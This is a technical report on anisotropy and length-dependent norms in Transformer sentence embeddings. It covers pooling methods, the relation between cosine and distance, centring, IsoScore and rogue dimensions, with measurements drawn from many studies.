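# Anisotropy and length-dependent norms in Transformer sentence embeddings

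## What does it mean to compare two sentences as vectors?

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred to a few thousand, that represents a sentence or a longer text. A neural network computes the list, and a given network always produces lists of the same size, however long the text is. The numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space of many dimensions, or equivalently of a vector, an arrow from the origin to that point. Software can compare two texts by measuring the distance between their points or the angle between their vectors. In *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list the main uses as document search, clustering, spotting duplicates and paraphrases, and finding passages for a chatbot to use. All of these rely on the assumption that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors.

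Two properties of these vectors, anisotropy and length-dependent norms, interfere with that assumption. Anisotropy means that the vectors crowd into a small range of directions, so unrelated sentences look alike. A length-dependent norm means that the size of a sentence's vector varies with the number of words, whatever they mean. Both properties result from how the network builds the vectors.

### From text to token vectors

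Nearly all current embedding models are Transformers, a network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A Transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. It adds information about the token's position, because the rest of the design does not account for word order. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with a self-attention step and a feed-forward step. In the self-attention step, the layer computes a weighted sum, for each token, of vectors derived from the tokens in the text, which is how a token's vector picks up information about its neighbours. In the feed-forward step, a small network processes each token's vector separately. The layer adds the result of each step to the vector that went in, so a token's vector changes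 by successive updates.

The original Transformer had six such layers in its encoder and used 512 numbers per position. BERT (Devlin et al., 2018), a language model built from the same encoder design, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per position in its smaller version. After every layer of that version, a ten-token sentence has ten vectors of 768 numbers, called token vectors. In the early layers, the vector for "dog" is much the same in any sentence, but in later layers it depends on the rest of the sentence. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that the vectors of one word in different contexts become less similar towards the top layers of BERT and GPT-2.

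In BERT, attention lets each position draw on the whole text, but in models that generate text from left to right, such as GPT-2 and most chatbots since, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. This difference affects which single token could reasonably represent a whole sentence.

### From token vectors to one vector

The network has now produced one vector per token, and the comparison needs one vector per sentence. Pooling is the name for the step in between. The most common method is mean pooling, which averages the token vectors. For a sentence with token vectors h₁, …, hₙ the sentence embedding is

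h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n.

Mean pooling counts every token equally and keeps only the average of the token vectors, so two texts with quite different sets of token vectors could end up at nearly the same point. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured how often this happens on 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, with a score from 0 (no information lost this way) to 1. Plain BERT averaged 0.396, while GTE-base, which was built from BERT and tuned for comparing texts, averaged 0.018. At least some tuned models therefore show almost none of this loss.

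A second method uses the final-layer vector of a special classification token, which BERT adds to the start of every input, as a summary of the text. Because BERT's attention runs in both directions, this token can collect information from every word, but whether that information is useful depends on training. Devlin and colleagues warned in a footnote that the vector is not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose.

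In a left-to-right model, the first position cannot represent the whole text because it receives nothing from the words after it. Only the last position can draw on the entire text, so last-token pooling uses its vector. For the Qwen3 embedding models (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Qwen3 Embedding*), the software appends an end-of-text token to the input and keeps the final-layer vector at that token. The weakness of this method is that information from the whole text must reach one position. According to *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025), the quality of last-token embeddings falls sharply as the input grows, because an early token's influence on the last one can fade with depth. The quality of mean-pooled embeddings declines less.

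No pooling method is best on every task. *EmbeddingGemma* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) trained versions of one Google model that differed only in pooling. Mean pooling scored 53.6 on a multilingual benchmark, slightly ahead of first-token pooling, last-token pooling and a learned weighted average, which scored between 52.6 and 53.1. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared pooling methods for detecting environmental, social and governance themes in text. Last-token pooling did best on the environmental task, and max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each coordinate, did best on the other two. Mean pooling is still the usual default, and it makes the effect of text length easiest to calculate.

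Pooling alone does not make a language model good at comparing sentences, so a sentence encoder is also trained on sentence pairs to make the angle between two embeddings reflect how related the sentences are. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) measured the benefit by comparing cosine similarity (defined below) with human ratings of sentence pairs on seven datasets, where a score of 100 would mean the two rankings agree perfectly. Averaged BERT token vectors scored 54.81, BERT's classification token scored 29.19, and the model trained on sentence pairs scored 74.89. Most later encoders use contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of matching texts together and pushes those of other texts apart.

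### Norm, angle and distance

Take two embeddings a and b with d coordinates each. The norm of a, written ‖a‖, is the distance from the origin to its tip:

‖a‖ = √(a₁² + a₂² + … + a_d²).

A vector's norm is its length in the geometric sense. Because sentences also have lengths, this report uses "norm" for vectors and "length" for the number of tokens or words in a text.

The dot product, a·b = a₁b₁ + … + a_d b_d, multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. It also equals ‖a‖‖b‖cos θ, where θ is the angle between the vectors, so it grows as the vectors align and, when θ is below 90°, as either one gets longer. Dividing by the norms gives cosine similarity, cos θ = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Euclidean distance is the norm of the difference, ‖a − b‖. The difference vector b − a is a natural way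 to picture a change from one sentence to another, such as from a statement to its negation.

Distance and cosine are not independent measures, and a short derivation gives the relation between them. Expanding the square,

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a·b = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2‖a‖‖b‖cos θ.

Now subtract 2‖a‖‖b‖ and add it back. The subtracted copy completes a square with the first two terms, and the added copy joins the cosine:

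‖a − b‖² = (‖a‖ − ‖b‖)² + 2‖a‖‖b‖(1 − cos θ).

The first term depends only on the two norms and is zero when they are equal. The second is zero when the vectors point the same way. Distance therefore combines differences in norm and angle, and we cannot tell from the distance alone how much each contributes. The second term is also multiplied by the product of the norms, so the same angle produces a larger distance between large vectors than between small ones.

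A two-dimensional example shows how this can go wrong. In *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres*, Kulkarni (2026) assigns made-up vectors to three short phrases: (1, 0) to "cancer therapy", (0.8, 0.6) to "tumor treatment" and (0, 1) to "weather forecast". Kulkarni then multiplies the "tumor treatment" vector by five, giving (4, 3), which changes its norm but not its direction. The identity splits each squared distance from "cancer therapy" as follows.

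| Phrase | Vector | Norm | Cosine | Norm term | Angle term | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tumor treatment | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| tumor treatment, times five | (4, 3) | 5 | 0.8 | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| weather forecast | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The tumor phrase is the better match by cosine in both versions, but its enlarged version is a far worse match than the weather forecast by distance. The norm term contributes 16 of the 18 units of squared distance. The angle term also depends on the norms, so an angle of about 37 degrees at norm 5 contributes as much as a right angle at norm 1.

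L2 normalisation removes the norms by dividing each vector by its own: â = a / ‖a‖. The direction stays the same and the tip moves to the unit sphere, the set of all points at distance 1 from the origin. In the table, this turns (4, 3) back into (0.8, 0.6). For two normalised vectors the norm term is zero and the product of the norms is 1, so the identity shrinks to

‖â − b̂‖² = 2(1 − cos θ).

When embeddings are scaled to unit length, Euclidean distance and cosine give the same similarity ranking of pairs, and the dot product equals the cosine. Hara and colleagues describe unit-norm embeddings as standard practice in applications. Normalizing discards the norm, which matters only if the norm carried information. If a large norm indicated high confidence, for instance, normalizing would remove that signal.

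### Clouds of vectors, isotropy and centring

A cosine of 0.8 between two sentence vectors means little until we know what cosine two unrelated sentences would get from the same model. That depends on how the model's vectors are distributed as a group.

Vectors are isotropic if they spread evenly over all directions, and anisotropic if they favour some directions over others. Ethayarajh describes anisotropic vectors as lying in a narrow cone. The usual test is the random-pair cosine, the average cosine similarity of randomly chosen pairs. It is 0 for isotropic vectors, and the closer it is to 1, the narrower the cone. Individual pairs of isotropic vectors deviate from 0, but very little in high dimensions. In 768 dimensions the typical deviation is about 1/√768, or 0.04, so a cosine of 0.3 would be a strong sign that two vectors have something in common.

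A cloud of points around the origin might include (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The points lie in every direction from the origin, and (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are exact opposites, with cosine −1. If the entire cloud moves ten units to the right, these four points become (11, 0), (10, 1), (9, 0) and (10, −1). The distances between them stay the same, but they now lie in nearly the same direction from the origin. The former opposites have a cosine of exactly 1, and no pair among the four has a cosine below 0.98, so cosine barely reflects how the points are arranged.

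The common mean, μ, is the average of the vectors that a model produces on some collection of texts. In the shifted cloud it is (10, 0). Centring means subtracting μ from every vector, which moves the centre of the cloud to the origin and makes the angles informative again. It doesn't change the distance between two vectors, as long as they aren't normalised before or after. In practice μ is an estimate that depends on the collection, so a μ computed from news articles and one computed from forum posts can give different cosines for the same pair of sentences.

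A cloud of embeddings can be centred on the origin and still be anisotropic, for example when most points lie far out along one axis in both directions. About half of all random pairs then have a cosine near 1 and half near −1, so the average is close to 0 and does not reveal the anisotropy. Centring leaves such a cloud unchanged, but whitening corrects it by also rescaling the directions until all have equal variance.

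### Two problems for sentence comparison

Real embeddings resemble the shifted cloud more than the one around the origin, at least when they come from language models without sentence-level training. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, embedded 915,225 Reddit comments with DeBERTa-v3, a language model in the BERT family, using mean pooling. Random pairs of comments had an average cosine of 0.924, compared with 0.111 for the sentence encoder all-mpnet-base-v2. The first problem is therefore that nearly all texts share a direction, which accounts for most of the cosine between two sentences in a model like DeBERTa. A cosine of 0.92 from such a model is no evidence that the sentences are related.

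The second problem is that mean pooling makes a sentence's vector depend on the sentence's length. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, model each token vector as a common mean μ plus random variation. Averaging over n tokens preserves μ and shrinks the variation in proportion to 1/√n. A short sentence's vector therefore retains more variation, which increases its norm and tilts it away from μ, while a long text's vector is close to μ in both norm and direction. L2 normalisation equalises the norms but doesn't change the directions, so a length effect can remain. When Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 comments to their first 150 words and then to their first 10, the average cosine between comments fell from 0.968 to 0.904, even though they had normalised every vector.

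## How do we know that Transformer embeddings crowd into a narrow cone?

DeBERTa's random-pair cosine of 0.924 comes from one model and one website. The broader claim that vectors inside Transformers generally crowd into a narrow cone rests on about a decade of similar measurements. Researchers first measured single words and later sentences, and the word and sentence figures are not interchangeable.

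### Static word vectors

Before BERT, most language software used static word vectors, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. Skip-gram, for example, learns a word's vector from the words that tend to occur near it. Mimno and Thompson found in *The Strange Geometry of Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling* (2017) that these vectors are not isotropic. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) removed the common mean and a few dominant directions from several kinds of static vectors. This improved results on word similarity, analogies and sentence similarity in more than one language, apparently because the shared components had interfered with comparisons between vectors.

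### Ethayarajh's measurements

Ethayarajh studied how strongly a word's vector depends on its context in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, which required measuring the cone. ELMo is a recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time and has no self-attention, so its results help show whether the cone occurs only in Transformers. BERT (the smaller, case-sensitive version) and GPT-2 have 12 layers and ELMo has two. Ethayarajh counted the input vectors, before any mixing with neighbouring words, as layer 0.

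The text came from the SemEval similarity tasks of 2012 to 2016, yearly competitions in which systems rate how alike two sentences are. The same words recur in different contexts. For example, "dog" appears in one sentence about a panda dog on a road and in another about a dog trying to get some bacon. Ethayarajh left out words with fewer than five different contexts.

The study used three measures. For the first, let v₁, …, vₙ be the vectors that one layer gives to the word w in n different sentences. Self-similarity is their average cosine over all pairs:

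SelfSim(w) = (1 / (n² − n)) Σⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ cos(vⱼ, vₖ).

It equals 1 if context makes no difference to the vector. Intra-sentence similarity compares each word in a sentence s with the mean-pooled vector h̄ of that sentence, where n is now the number of words:

IntraSim(s) = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(h̄, hᵢ).

Maximum explainable variance starts from the matrix whose rows are v₁, …, vₙ. Its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … describe how much of the vectors lies along successive perpendicular directions, and the measure is the share of the first:

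MEV(w) = σ₁² / Σᵢ σᵢ².

Ethayarajh treats this share as an upper limit on how well a single static vector could replace all the contextual vectors of a word.

All three measures are misleading if unrelated words also score high. Ethayarajh therefore computed a separate baseline for each layer from 1,000 randomly sampled word representations and subtracted it. For the first two measures, the baseline is the average cosine similarity between random words from different contexts. For the third, it is the share of variance along the first direction in a random set of words.

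### What a cosine of 0.95 is worth

Suppose a word has a self-similarity of 0.95, meaning that its vectors in different contexts have an average cosine of 0.95. In an isotropic space, this would mean that context hardly affects the word's vector. But if random words have an average cosine of 0.99, context affects it strongly, and the adjusted self-similarity is 0.95 − 0.99 = −0.04. The two cosines correspond to angles of about 18° and 8°, and to squared distances of 0.10 and 0.02 after L2 normalisation. Two uses of the same word would therefore be, on average, five times as far apart in squared distance as two random words.

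Subtracting the baseline from the raw cosine gets the sign right but can leave very small numbers. With a baseline of 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found baselines above 0.90 for unrelated questions in several Qwen models, and its normalisation also divides the difference by one minus the baseline. This turns a raw cosine of 0.995 into 0.5 if the baseline is 0.99, but into about 0.99 if the baseline is 0.111, the value Liu and Shu found for all-mpnet-base.

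The random-pair cosine also has a simple geometric meaning. Take N vectors, normalise them to u₁, …, u_N, and let ū be their average. Then

‖ū‖² = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ·uⱼ.

The right-hand side is the average cosine over all pairs, including the N pairs of a vector with itself, which have little effect when N is large. The average cosine between random pairs is therefore approximately the squared norm of the mean unit vector. It is near 0 if the unit vectors cancel out. If it is 0.99, the mean vector has a norm of 0.995, so the unit vectors barely cancel.

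Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, measured the random-pair cosine in three code models, along with a mean-norm ratio, which is the norm of the average vector divided by the average norm. If all vectors had the same norm, the square of this ratio would equal the random-pair cosine. The lowest ratios across layers were 0.85, 0.92 and 0.97, which square to 0.72, 0.85 and 0.94, close to the lowest cosines of 0.74, 0.84 and 0.94. In these models, at least, the random-pair cosine almost entirely measures the common mean.

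### What the 2019 study found

Pairs of random words had an average cosine similarity above zero in every layer of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 except ELMo's input layer. In GPT-2 the average was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in layer 12. The cone also tended to narrow with depth in BERT and ELMo, though BERT's next-to-last layer was more anisotropic than its last.

Self-similarity fell with depth in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, both before and after the adjustment. In the last layer of GPT-2 the adjusted value was close to zero, so the vectors for two occurrences of "dog" were hardly more alike than those for "dog" and a random word. The words with the lowest self-similarity included "the", "of" and "to", which have hardly any distinct senses. Ethayarajh concluded that the variety of contexts a word appears in changes its vector more than having multiple meanings does.

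Intra-sentence similarity, the average cosine between a sentence's word vectors and their mean, rose with depth in ELMo. In BERT it mostly fell with depth but stayed above the baseline, which is the average cosine between random words. In GPT-2 it was no higher than the baseline. In ELMo and BERT it exceeded the baseline by more than 0.20 in all but one layer, partly because the mean includes each word being compared with it. For example, ten perpendicular vectors of equal norm have cosines of 0 with one another, but each has a cosine of 1/√10, or about 0.32, with their mean. The baseline doesn't correct for this effect because it compares pairs of words.

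The best-known result, from the third measure, is that after the adjustment a single direction explained on average less than 5% of the variance in a word's vectors, in every layer of every model. Ethayarajh took this as evidence that static vectors would poorly replace contextual ones, and that the models do not simply choose from a short list of senses for each word.

The 5% supports less than that. The formula as written cannot produce such low values, because for vectors of equal norm, the share of the first singular value is at least as large as their average cosine. In the middle layers of GPT-2, even random words have an average cosine of about 0.6, yet the unadjusted share there was only around 30%. The reported values make sense if the calculation first subtracted each word's mean vector, as principal component analysis normally does. But that mean is the obvious candidate for a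 static vector, so the calculation would have removed it before testing. On this reading, the 5% shows that a word's vectors scatter around their mean in many directions, but not how far they lie from it, which is what matters for a static replacement. The evidence for the cone doesn't depend on this point.

### The same test on other models

Bihani and Rayz (2021), in *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)*, repeated the random-word test on BERT, GPT-2, XLNet and ELECTRA, all with 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector. They again sampled 1,000 words per layer, this time from texts with labelled word senses. GPT-2 and XLNet had much narrower cones than BERT and ELECTRA. The ten directions with the most variance held 17% to 24% of the total in BERT and up to 97% in GPT-2.

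Measurements of newer models suggest that the cone arises mostly after the embedding table, which supplies the tokens' starting vectors. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) measured the average pairwise cosine in six such tables. It was 0.01 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.02 for Qwen3-32B, 0.05 for GPT-OSS-120B, 0.06 for Gemma-3-1B, 0.13 for Llama-3.2-1B, and 0.45 for SmolLM2-135M, the smallest of the six. The paper also calls GPT-OSS-120B about 60 times as anisotropic as the next model, but that comparison uses the norm of the table's mean vector, which grows with the scale of the whole table. By cosine, the GPT-OSS-120B table is close to isotropic.

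Seven years after GPT-2, the token vectors of ordinary language models still lie in a very narrow cone. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) ran 1,012 sentences in each of ten languages through 21 models from five open families, with between 125 million and 14 billion parameters. They measured the cosine between 5,000 random pairs of token vectors per layer. At the layer where the representations of the ten languages overlapped most, the cosine was 0.99 in Qwen3-8B (layer 14 of 36) and SmolLM3-3B (layer 10 of 36). The lowest value among the 21 models was 0.86, in BLOOM-560M.

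Anisotropy varies greatly with depth, so a figure for a model's anisotropy is incomplete without the layer. The pattern also differs between models. In four of the five families that Holmström and colleagues tested, the cosine rose quickly after the input, stayed level for many layers and dropped sharply in the last two. In GPT-2, it rose at the end instead. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, ran the random-word test on Llama models and saw a jump in the second layer, a fall, and then another rise towards the top. CodeLlama, one of the three code models, had its lowest values around the middle.

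A narrow cone distorts measurements that rely on angles, but it does not imply a weak model. In the comparison by Holmström and colleagues, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 had some of the highest cosines and were also the best at transferring a skill learned in English to other languages.

### From words to sentences

A model's sentence embeddings can crowd together more than its token vectors do, because mean pooling shrinks the variation between tokens but not their common mean. ELECTRA may be an example. Its vectors for random words had a low average cosine in Bihani and Rayz's test because they form several dense groups, but its mean-pooled sentences have an average cosine of 0.907. The corpora differ, so pooling is only a likely reason for the gap.

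The second ELECTRA figure comes from *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026), the widest comparison of sentence embeddings so far. Parupudi ran 19 encoders on the same seven English datasets of sentence pairs and computed the random-pair cosine of the pooled embeddings. The table shows 12 of the encoders.

| Model | Trained to match texts by cosine? | Pooling | Random-pair cosine |
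|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | no | mean | 0.996 |
| RoBERTa-base | no | mean | 0.954 |
| ELECTRA-base | no | mean | 0.907 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | no | last token | 0.753 |
| E5-large | yes | mean | 0.696 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | no | last token | 0.572 |
| BERT-base | no | mean | 0.549 |
| Mistral-7B | no | last token | 0.466 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | yes | last token | 0.406 |
| BGE-base | yes | first token | 0.316 |
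| all-MiniLM-L6 | yes | mean | 0.018 |
| all-mpnet-base | yes | mean | 0.016 |

The random-pair cosines in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 60. A cosine of 0.5 between two sentences would be far above chance for all-MiniLM-L6, roughly average for BERT and very low for GPT-2. Training on matching texts does not by itself guarantee a low random-pair cosine, since E5-large has a higher one than plain BERT. Parupudi nevertheless finds cosine the right choice for E5-large, because the variance of its embeddings is well spread around the mean. The next section covers this and other objections to the random-pair cosine as a summary of anisotropy.

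Published figures for the same model can also differ. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, cite earlier work for an average cosine similarity of around 0.99 between mean-pooled BERT embeddings, compared with Parupudi's 0.549. Differences in layer and text could account for some of the gap. But closely related models can also differ widely on identical text. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) compared four BERT-style encoders with mean pooling on the same 400 Turkish sentences and got 0.785, 0.923, 0.941 and 0.984.

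The choice of texts matters most for encoders whose embeddings are widely spread. In *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation*, Ceccherini, Lawson and Salhan (2026) embedded 2,168 invoices from clients of a British accountancy firm. They compared the last layers of plain DeBERTa-v3 and all-MiniLM-L6, the sentence encoder with a random-pair cosine of 0.018 in the table. They tried three formats: vendor, date and price only; the same fields plus a list of the items bought; and the second format with a label such as "Vendor Name:" before each field.

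The sentence encoder gave 0.365, 0.282 and 0.496 for the three invoice formats. Mean-pooled DeBERTa gave 0.973, 0.933 and 0.949, and DeBERTa's classification token stayed above 0.99 throughout. Invoices are alike, and the labels add the same words to every one, so much of the sentence encoder's rise from 0.018 comes from the texts themselves. DeBERTa's values for invoices are close to its value for Reddit comments because the common direction is so dominant that a change of subject matter has little effect.

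The cone also makes it harder to separate invoice categories by cosine similarity. In the second format, the sentence encoder gave an average cosine of 0.478 between invoices from the same accounting category and 0.249 between invoices from different ones. For mean-pooled DeBERTa, the averages were 0.938 and 0.930. DeBERTa's vectors still separate the categories a little, but the difference is only 0.008 and every pair scores above 0.9, so a threshold of, say, 0.8 would accept them all.

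### Large language models and state-space models

People often compare whole prompts in large language models by their last-token vectors, and the results vary more than you would expect from the token-level figures. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared last-token vectors from different prompts at every layer but the final one. The average cosine was around 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model and around 0.8 for a Pythia model, and it changed little from layer to layer. Parupudi's last-token figures, 0.466 for Mistral-7B and 0.580 for Pythia-410M, are in the same order but much closer together. The low Llama and Mistral values are the clearest exception to the idea that every Transformer has a narrow cone, at least when prompts are compared by their last-token vectors.

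The cone reappears with mean pooling. Diera and colleagues drew 10,000 random pairs from solutions to programming contests in 11 languages and measured every layer of their three code models. Across layers, the average cosine between the two programs in a pair ranged from 0.74 to 0.97 in CodeLlama-7B, from 0.84 to 0.95 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 0.94 to 0.98 in StarEncoder, a much smaller BERT-type model.

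Networks without self-attention can also produce embeddings that crowd into a narrow cone. ELMo was an earlier example, and state-space models are a recent one. Mamba, the best-known state-space model, replaces attention with a fixed-size state that it updates token by token. Wagh and Singh tested a 130-million-parameter version on STS-B, a standard set of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. The average cosine over its 1,500 pairs was 0.9966 for mean-pooled outputs and 0.9992 for the raw final state. RoBERTa's averages were 0.984 with mean pooling and 0.9985 with its first token. Many of the benchmark's pairs are close in meaning, so these averages should be somewhat higher than for random pairs.

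Wagh and Singh also tested Mamba on ten sentences about unrelated subjects, such as cats, quantum mechanics and stock markets. The raw final states had an average cosine of 0.9999, and the first eight numbers of each vector agreed to about three decimal places. A classifier they trained on such states to judge whether sentences are grammatical gave the same answer for all 1,043 test sentences. The mean-pooled outputs of the same ten sentences had an average cosine of 0.453, which is hard to reconcile with 0.9966 on STS-B, even allowing for the related pairs in that dataset. Ten sentences are a small sample, and the mean-pooled figure for Mamba remains uncertain, but the final states were nearly identical in both tests.

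## What is the cone made of, and why does training produce it?

A random-pair cosine of 0.99 shows that a model's vectors point in nearly the same direction, but clouds with quite different shapes can produce the same value. Researchers use "anisotropy" for several of these shapes. In an offset cloud, the common mean lies far from the origin compared with the spread around it. In a cloud with outlier coordinates, a few of the several hundred numbers in each vector are much larger than the rest. In a stretched cloud, most of the variance around the mean lies along a few directions. Real embeddings often combine these shapes. Much of the disagreement about why training produces a cone comes from researchers explaining different shapes.

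Three invented clouds with 768 coordinates, the size of BERT's vectors, show the difference. The coordinates vary randomly and independently.

| Cloud | Mean | Standard deviation | Random-pair cosine | IsoScore (explained below) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even offset | 1 in every coordinate | 1 in every coordinate | 0.5 | 1 |
| One outlier coordinate | 27.7 in one coordinate, 0 in the others | 1 in every coordinate | 0.5 | 1 |
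| Stretched | 0 in every coordinate | 27.7 in one coordinate, 1 in the others | 0 | 0.004 |

In the first two clouds, the mean and the variation each contribute about 768 to a vector's squared norm. Two random vectors share only the mean, so their dot product is about 768 and their cosine about 0.5. One of these clouds is a rotation of the other, so the angles between vectors are the same in both. In the stretched cloud, as in the centred cloud in the first section, positive and negative cosines cancel in the average.

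### What the random-pair cosine measures

The previous section showed that the random-pair cosine is approximately ‖m‖², where m is the mean of the N normalised vectors. That average includes N pairs of a vector with itself, each with a cosine of 1. Leaving them out gives the exact value:

(N²‖m‖² − N) / (N(N − 1)) = (N‖m‖² − 1) / (N − 1).

For two opposite vectors, m is 0 and the formula correctly gives −1. For 1,000 vectors with ‖m‖² = 0.5, it gives 0.4995, so the correction hardly matters at ordinary sample sizes.

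The random-pair cosine therefore depends only on the norm of m. It also determines the total spread of the unit vectors, because their average squared distance from m is 1 − ‖m‖². A cosine of 0.99 means a spread of 0.01, but we cannot tell from it whether that spread lies along one direction or hundreds.

The vector m also differs from the common mean μ because it averages the vectors after L2 normalisation, whereas μ averages them before. If all norms are equal, the two point the same way. If a few vectors are very large, they can dominate μ, but every vector has equal weight in m.

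### Isotropy as even variance

Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) argue in *IsoScore* that the random-pair cosine does not measure isotropy. They use the statistical definition, under which a cloud is isotropic if its variance is equal in all directions, whatever its mean. By this definition, the two offset clouds in the table are perfectly isotropic.

Their score, IsoScore, starts with principal component analysis, which rotates the cloud so that its coordinates are uncorrelated. This gives a list of variances λ₁, …, λₙ, one for each of the n directions. The procedure rescales the list, measures its distance from a list of ones and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The algebra simplifies to two short formulas:

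k = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²), IsoScore = (k − 1) / (n − 1).

Here k is an effective number of dimensions. The score ranges from 0, when one direction has all the variance (k = 1), to 1, when all variances are equal (k = n). For the stretched cloud, k is 1535² / (768² + 767), or about 4 of 768 dimensions.

The main objection to the random-pair cosine is that centring brings it close to 0 even if the cloud remains badly stretched. Rudman and colleagues also showed the reverse error by sampling points from a ten-dimensional cloud with equal variances and moving its mean increasingly far from the origin. The random-pair cosine changed, but IsoScore did not.

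Rudman and colleagues make the same objection to the partition score, which Mu and Viswanath used for static word vectors, but the objection is less decisive for this score than for the random-pair cosine. For each unit vector c in a set of directions, the partition score sums exp(c·x) over all vectors x in the cloud, then divides the smallest sum by the largest. It is near 1 for an isotropic cloud. Rudman and colleagues expect it to be near 1 for any centred data, but Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, centred the token vectors of a sentence-similarity dataset and got scores of 0.010 for BERT, 0.015 for RoBERTa and practically zero for GPT-2. The exponential is sensitive to variance as well as to the mean, so a stretched cloud can score low even after centring.

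On Wikipedia text, Rudman and colleagues found an IsoScore below 0.18 for every layer of GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT. A score of 0.18 corresponds to about 139 effective dimensions out of 768. For GPT and GPT-2, the number of effective dimensions was close to one. IsoScore did not fall significantly with depth, which conflicts with the usual account that upper layers are more anisotropic.

They also found lower random-pair cosines than earlier studies and attributed the difference to those studies sampling as few as 1,000 pairs. This explanation is weak because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the average over 1,000 independent pairs has a standard error of at most about 0.03. Differences in text, layer or model version are more likely causes.

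IsoScore cannot replace the random-pair cosine for judging whether a cosine of 0.9 between two sentences is high, because that depends on the offset, which IsoScore excludes by design. The offset can be very large. In the same study, GPT-2's mean vector had coordinates ranging from −32.36 to 198.19.

### A few coordinates can make the cone

A mean vector with one coordinate near 200 suggests that the cone may lie almost along a single axis. We can check this by splitting the cosine into contributions from each coordinate. Since ‖m‖² = m₁² + … + m_d², coordinate i contributes mᵢ² to the random-pair cosine when N is large. For a single pair of vectors u and v, it contributes uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖‖v‖). In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) averaged this pairwise contribution over 500,000 random pairs of token vectors, taken from 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia text in sequences of 128.

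The table shows the most anisotropic layer of each Transformer, with two static models for comparison.

| Model | Layer | Random-pair cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | Share from the three largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% |
| BERT | 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% |
| Word2vec | – | 0.130 | 3.1% | 7.7% |
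| GloVe | – | 0.104 | 10.5% | 29.6% |

If m pointed in a random direction in 768 dimensions, each coordinate would contribute about 0.13% on average. Timkey and van Schijndel call the dominant coordinates "rogue dimensions". In the final layer of XLNet, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average −0.084.

A large coordinate with the same value in every vector would raise all cosines but leave their order mostly intact, because the differences between pairs would still come from the rest of the vector. To check whether this was the case, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top coordinates, recomputed the cosines of the same pairs and measured how much of the variance in the original cosines the new ones explained.

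For Word2vec, cosines computed without the top coordinate explained 99.8% of the variance in the full cosines. They explained only 2.8% in the final layer of XLNet and 4.6% in layer 11 of BERT. In GPT-2's final layer, they explained 81.9% with one coordinate removed and 23.2% with three removed. So the rogue dimensions also vary a lot, and which pairs count as similar depends mainly on them. In every Transformer, the published results for removing five coordinates match those for removing three to the third decimal. This looks like a copying error, so the five-coordinate results add no information.

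The models' predictions depend much less on these coordinates than cosine does. Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. In the final layer, the coordinates that dominated cosine did not dominate the predictions, though the mismatch was smaller in BERT. The rogue dimensions correlated strongly with a token's absolute position and with punctuation. In these layers, a cosine between two token vectors may therefore reflect the tokens' positions in the text more than their meanings.

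Outlier coordinates also survive pooling, because averaging cannot cancel a value that nearly all tokens share. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (Hämmerl, Fastowski et al., 2023) tested mean-pooled sentences from Tatoeba, a collection of translations. At layer 8 of XLM-R, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, random sentence pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.92. Coordinate 588 alone contributed 0.77 of it.

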